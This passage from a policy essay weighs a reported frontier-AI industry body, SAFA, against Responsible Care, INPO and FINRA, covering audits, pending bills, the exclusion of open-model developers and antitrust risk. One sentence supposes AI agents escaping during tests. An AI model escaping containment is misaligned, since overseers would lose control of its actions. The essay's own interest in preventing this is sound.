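In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For most of the following decade, they largely judged their own progress. The association did not require outside inspections, and it is not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

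Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

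Members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox thought some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a membership that anyone can get, and once enough of them join, outsiders learn nothing from a company's membership. The comparison cannot show exactly what members would have done without the programme, but it doesn't support the idea that a shared code and the example of other members are enough.

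Later research was less one-sided. In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care seemed to raise members' toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but seemed to cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. Both estimates depend on assumptions about why companies joined. One possible explanation for the difference is that companies used the programme's advice only when it served their interests. An explosion wrecks a company's own factory, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

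If the same is true of AI, SAFA could be good at preventing agents from escaping during tests, because escapes embarrass the company that owns them, but bad at persuading a company to delay releasing a profitable model. In some respects, the reported plan is more like Responsible Care than INPO.

| Body | Can a company stay out? | Who checks the members? | What happens to a bad performer? |
|---|---|---|---|
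| FINRA | Not if it deals with the public as a broker | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Fines, suspension or a ban |
| INPO | Only at great cost, since insurance depends on membership | Teams that include other operators' staff | A low grade in front of its peers, higher premiums and perhaps action by the regulator |
| Responsible Care until the mid-1990s | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Mainly the members themselves | Very little |
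| SAFA, as reported | Apparently | Certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA | Undecided |

SAFA's auditors would be an improvement on what the chemical companies had at first, since their association did not require outside certification until the 2000s. But an audit has little force if a company can ignore it. Insurers could charge companies more if they fail an audit, and large customers could refuse to buy a model that has not been audited.

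The government could also back SAFA's work. Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in December, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to verify safety. If either passed, SAFA or the auditors it certifies might take on that role with a regulator's backing, much as INPO had. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and leave less for SAFA to do.

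The experiments on sanctions suggest that the better the penalties worked, the less others could learn about a laboratory's intentions from its good conduct. That drawback seems acceptable when the danger is a catastrophe. A weak body might not make good conduct any more informative, since passing an easy audit reveals nothing about a company either.

### Those left outside

Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, will probably not face SAFA's first round of evaluations. SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough, but its founders have not said how membership would work. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, said the leading American laboratories were forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the dispute was not over whether AI needed guardrails but over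 "who writes them".

An older case shows how a standards body can harm competitors. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wiring in more kinds of building. Makers of steel tubing paid for 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued one of the steel companies. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company was not immune from antitrust law, even though many local governments adopted the association's code.

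SAFA could exclude open models even if nobody packed a meeting. Suppose its standard required developers to monitor users and cut off anyone who tried to build a weapon. Google can do that because customers use its main models on Google's computers. The developer of an open model can't, however safe the model is, because people run it on their own machines. Safety does justify stricter tests for open models before release, because a developer can't recall one after finding a dangerous flaw, but a harmless open model should be able to pass those tests.

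Leaving other companies out could also weaken SAFA's legal position. American law requires courts to judge standards bodies by the rule of reason, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body made up of three market leaders would find it hard to meet those conditions. Even if it did, the protection would cover the body and not the companies that take part in it.

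The three founders might well trust each other more after a year of working on SAFA. Some of that apparent trust could come from a common interest in keeping others out, as with their joint effort against Chinese companies that copied their models. More trust among the three would also do little to slow the race. In the stag hunt, a laboratory should slow down if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that its rivals will too. If it is 90% sure that each of its two SAFA partners will slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that both will is 81%. But if Meta must also slow down for slowing down to be worthwhile, and is only 50% likely to, the chance that all three will falls to about 41%, which is below the 2/3 needed.

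The founders do have a case for starting small. Three companies can agree on a standard much faster than thirty, and the White House asked these three to go first. Zuckerberg's opposition also helped defeat the version with government oversight, so Meta is partly responsible for the alternative. A developer with 50 employees whose models cannot do anything dangerous should not have to pay for the same audit as Google.

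But an objective threshold would deal with most of this. SAFA could publish the abilities that make a model subject to its rules, let outsiders comment on them and have people with no stake in any laboratory hear appeals. Responsible Care shows the danger of the opposite mistake, admitting everyone without checking them. Smaller developers could help write the standards without getting a seal of approval just for attending meetings. Meta would have more reason to trust the process if the first model to fail belonged to one of the founders and SAFA published the result.
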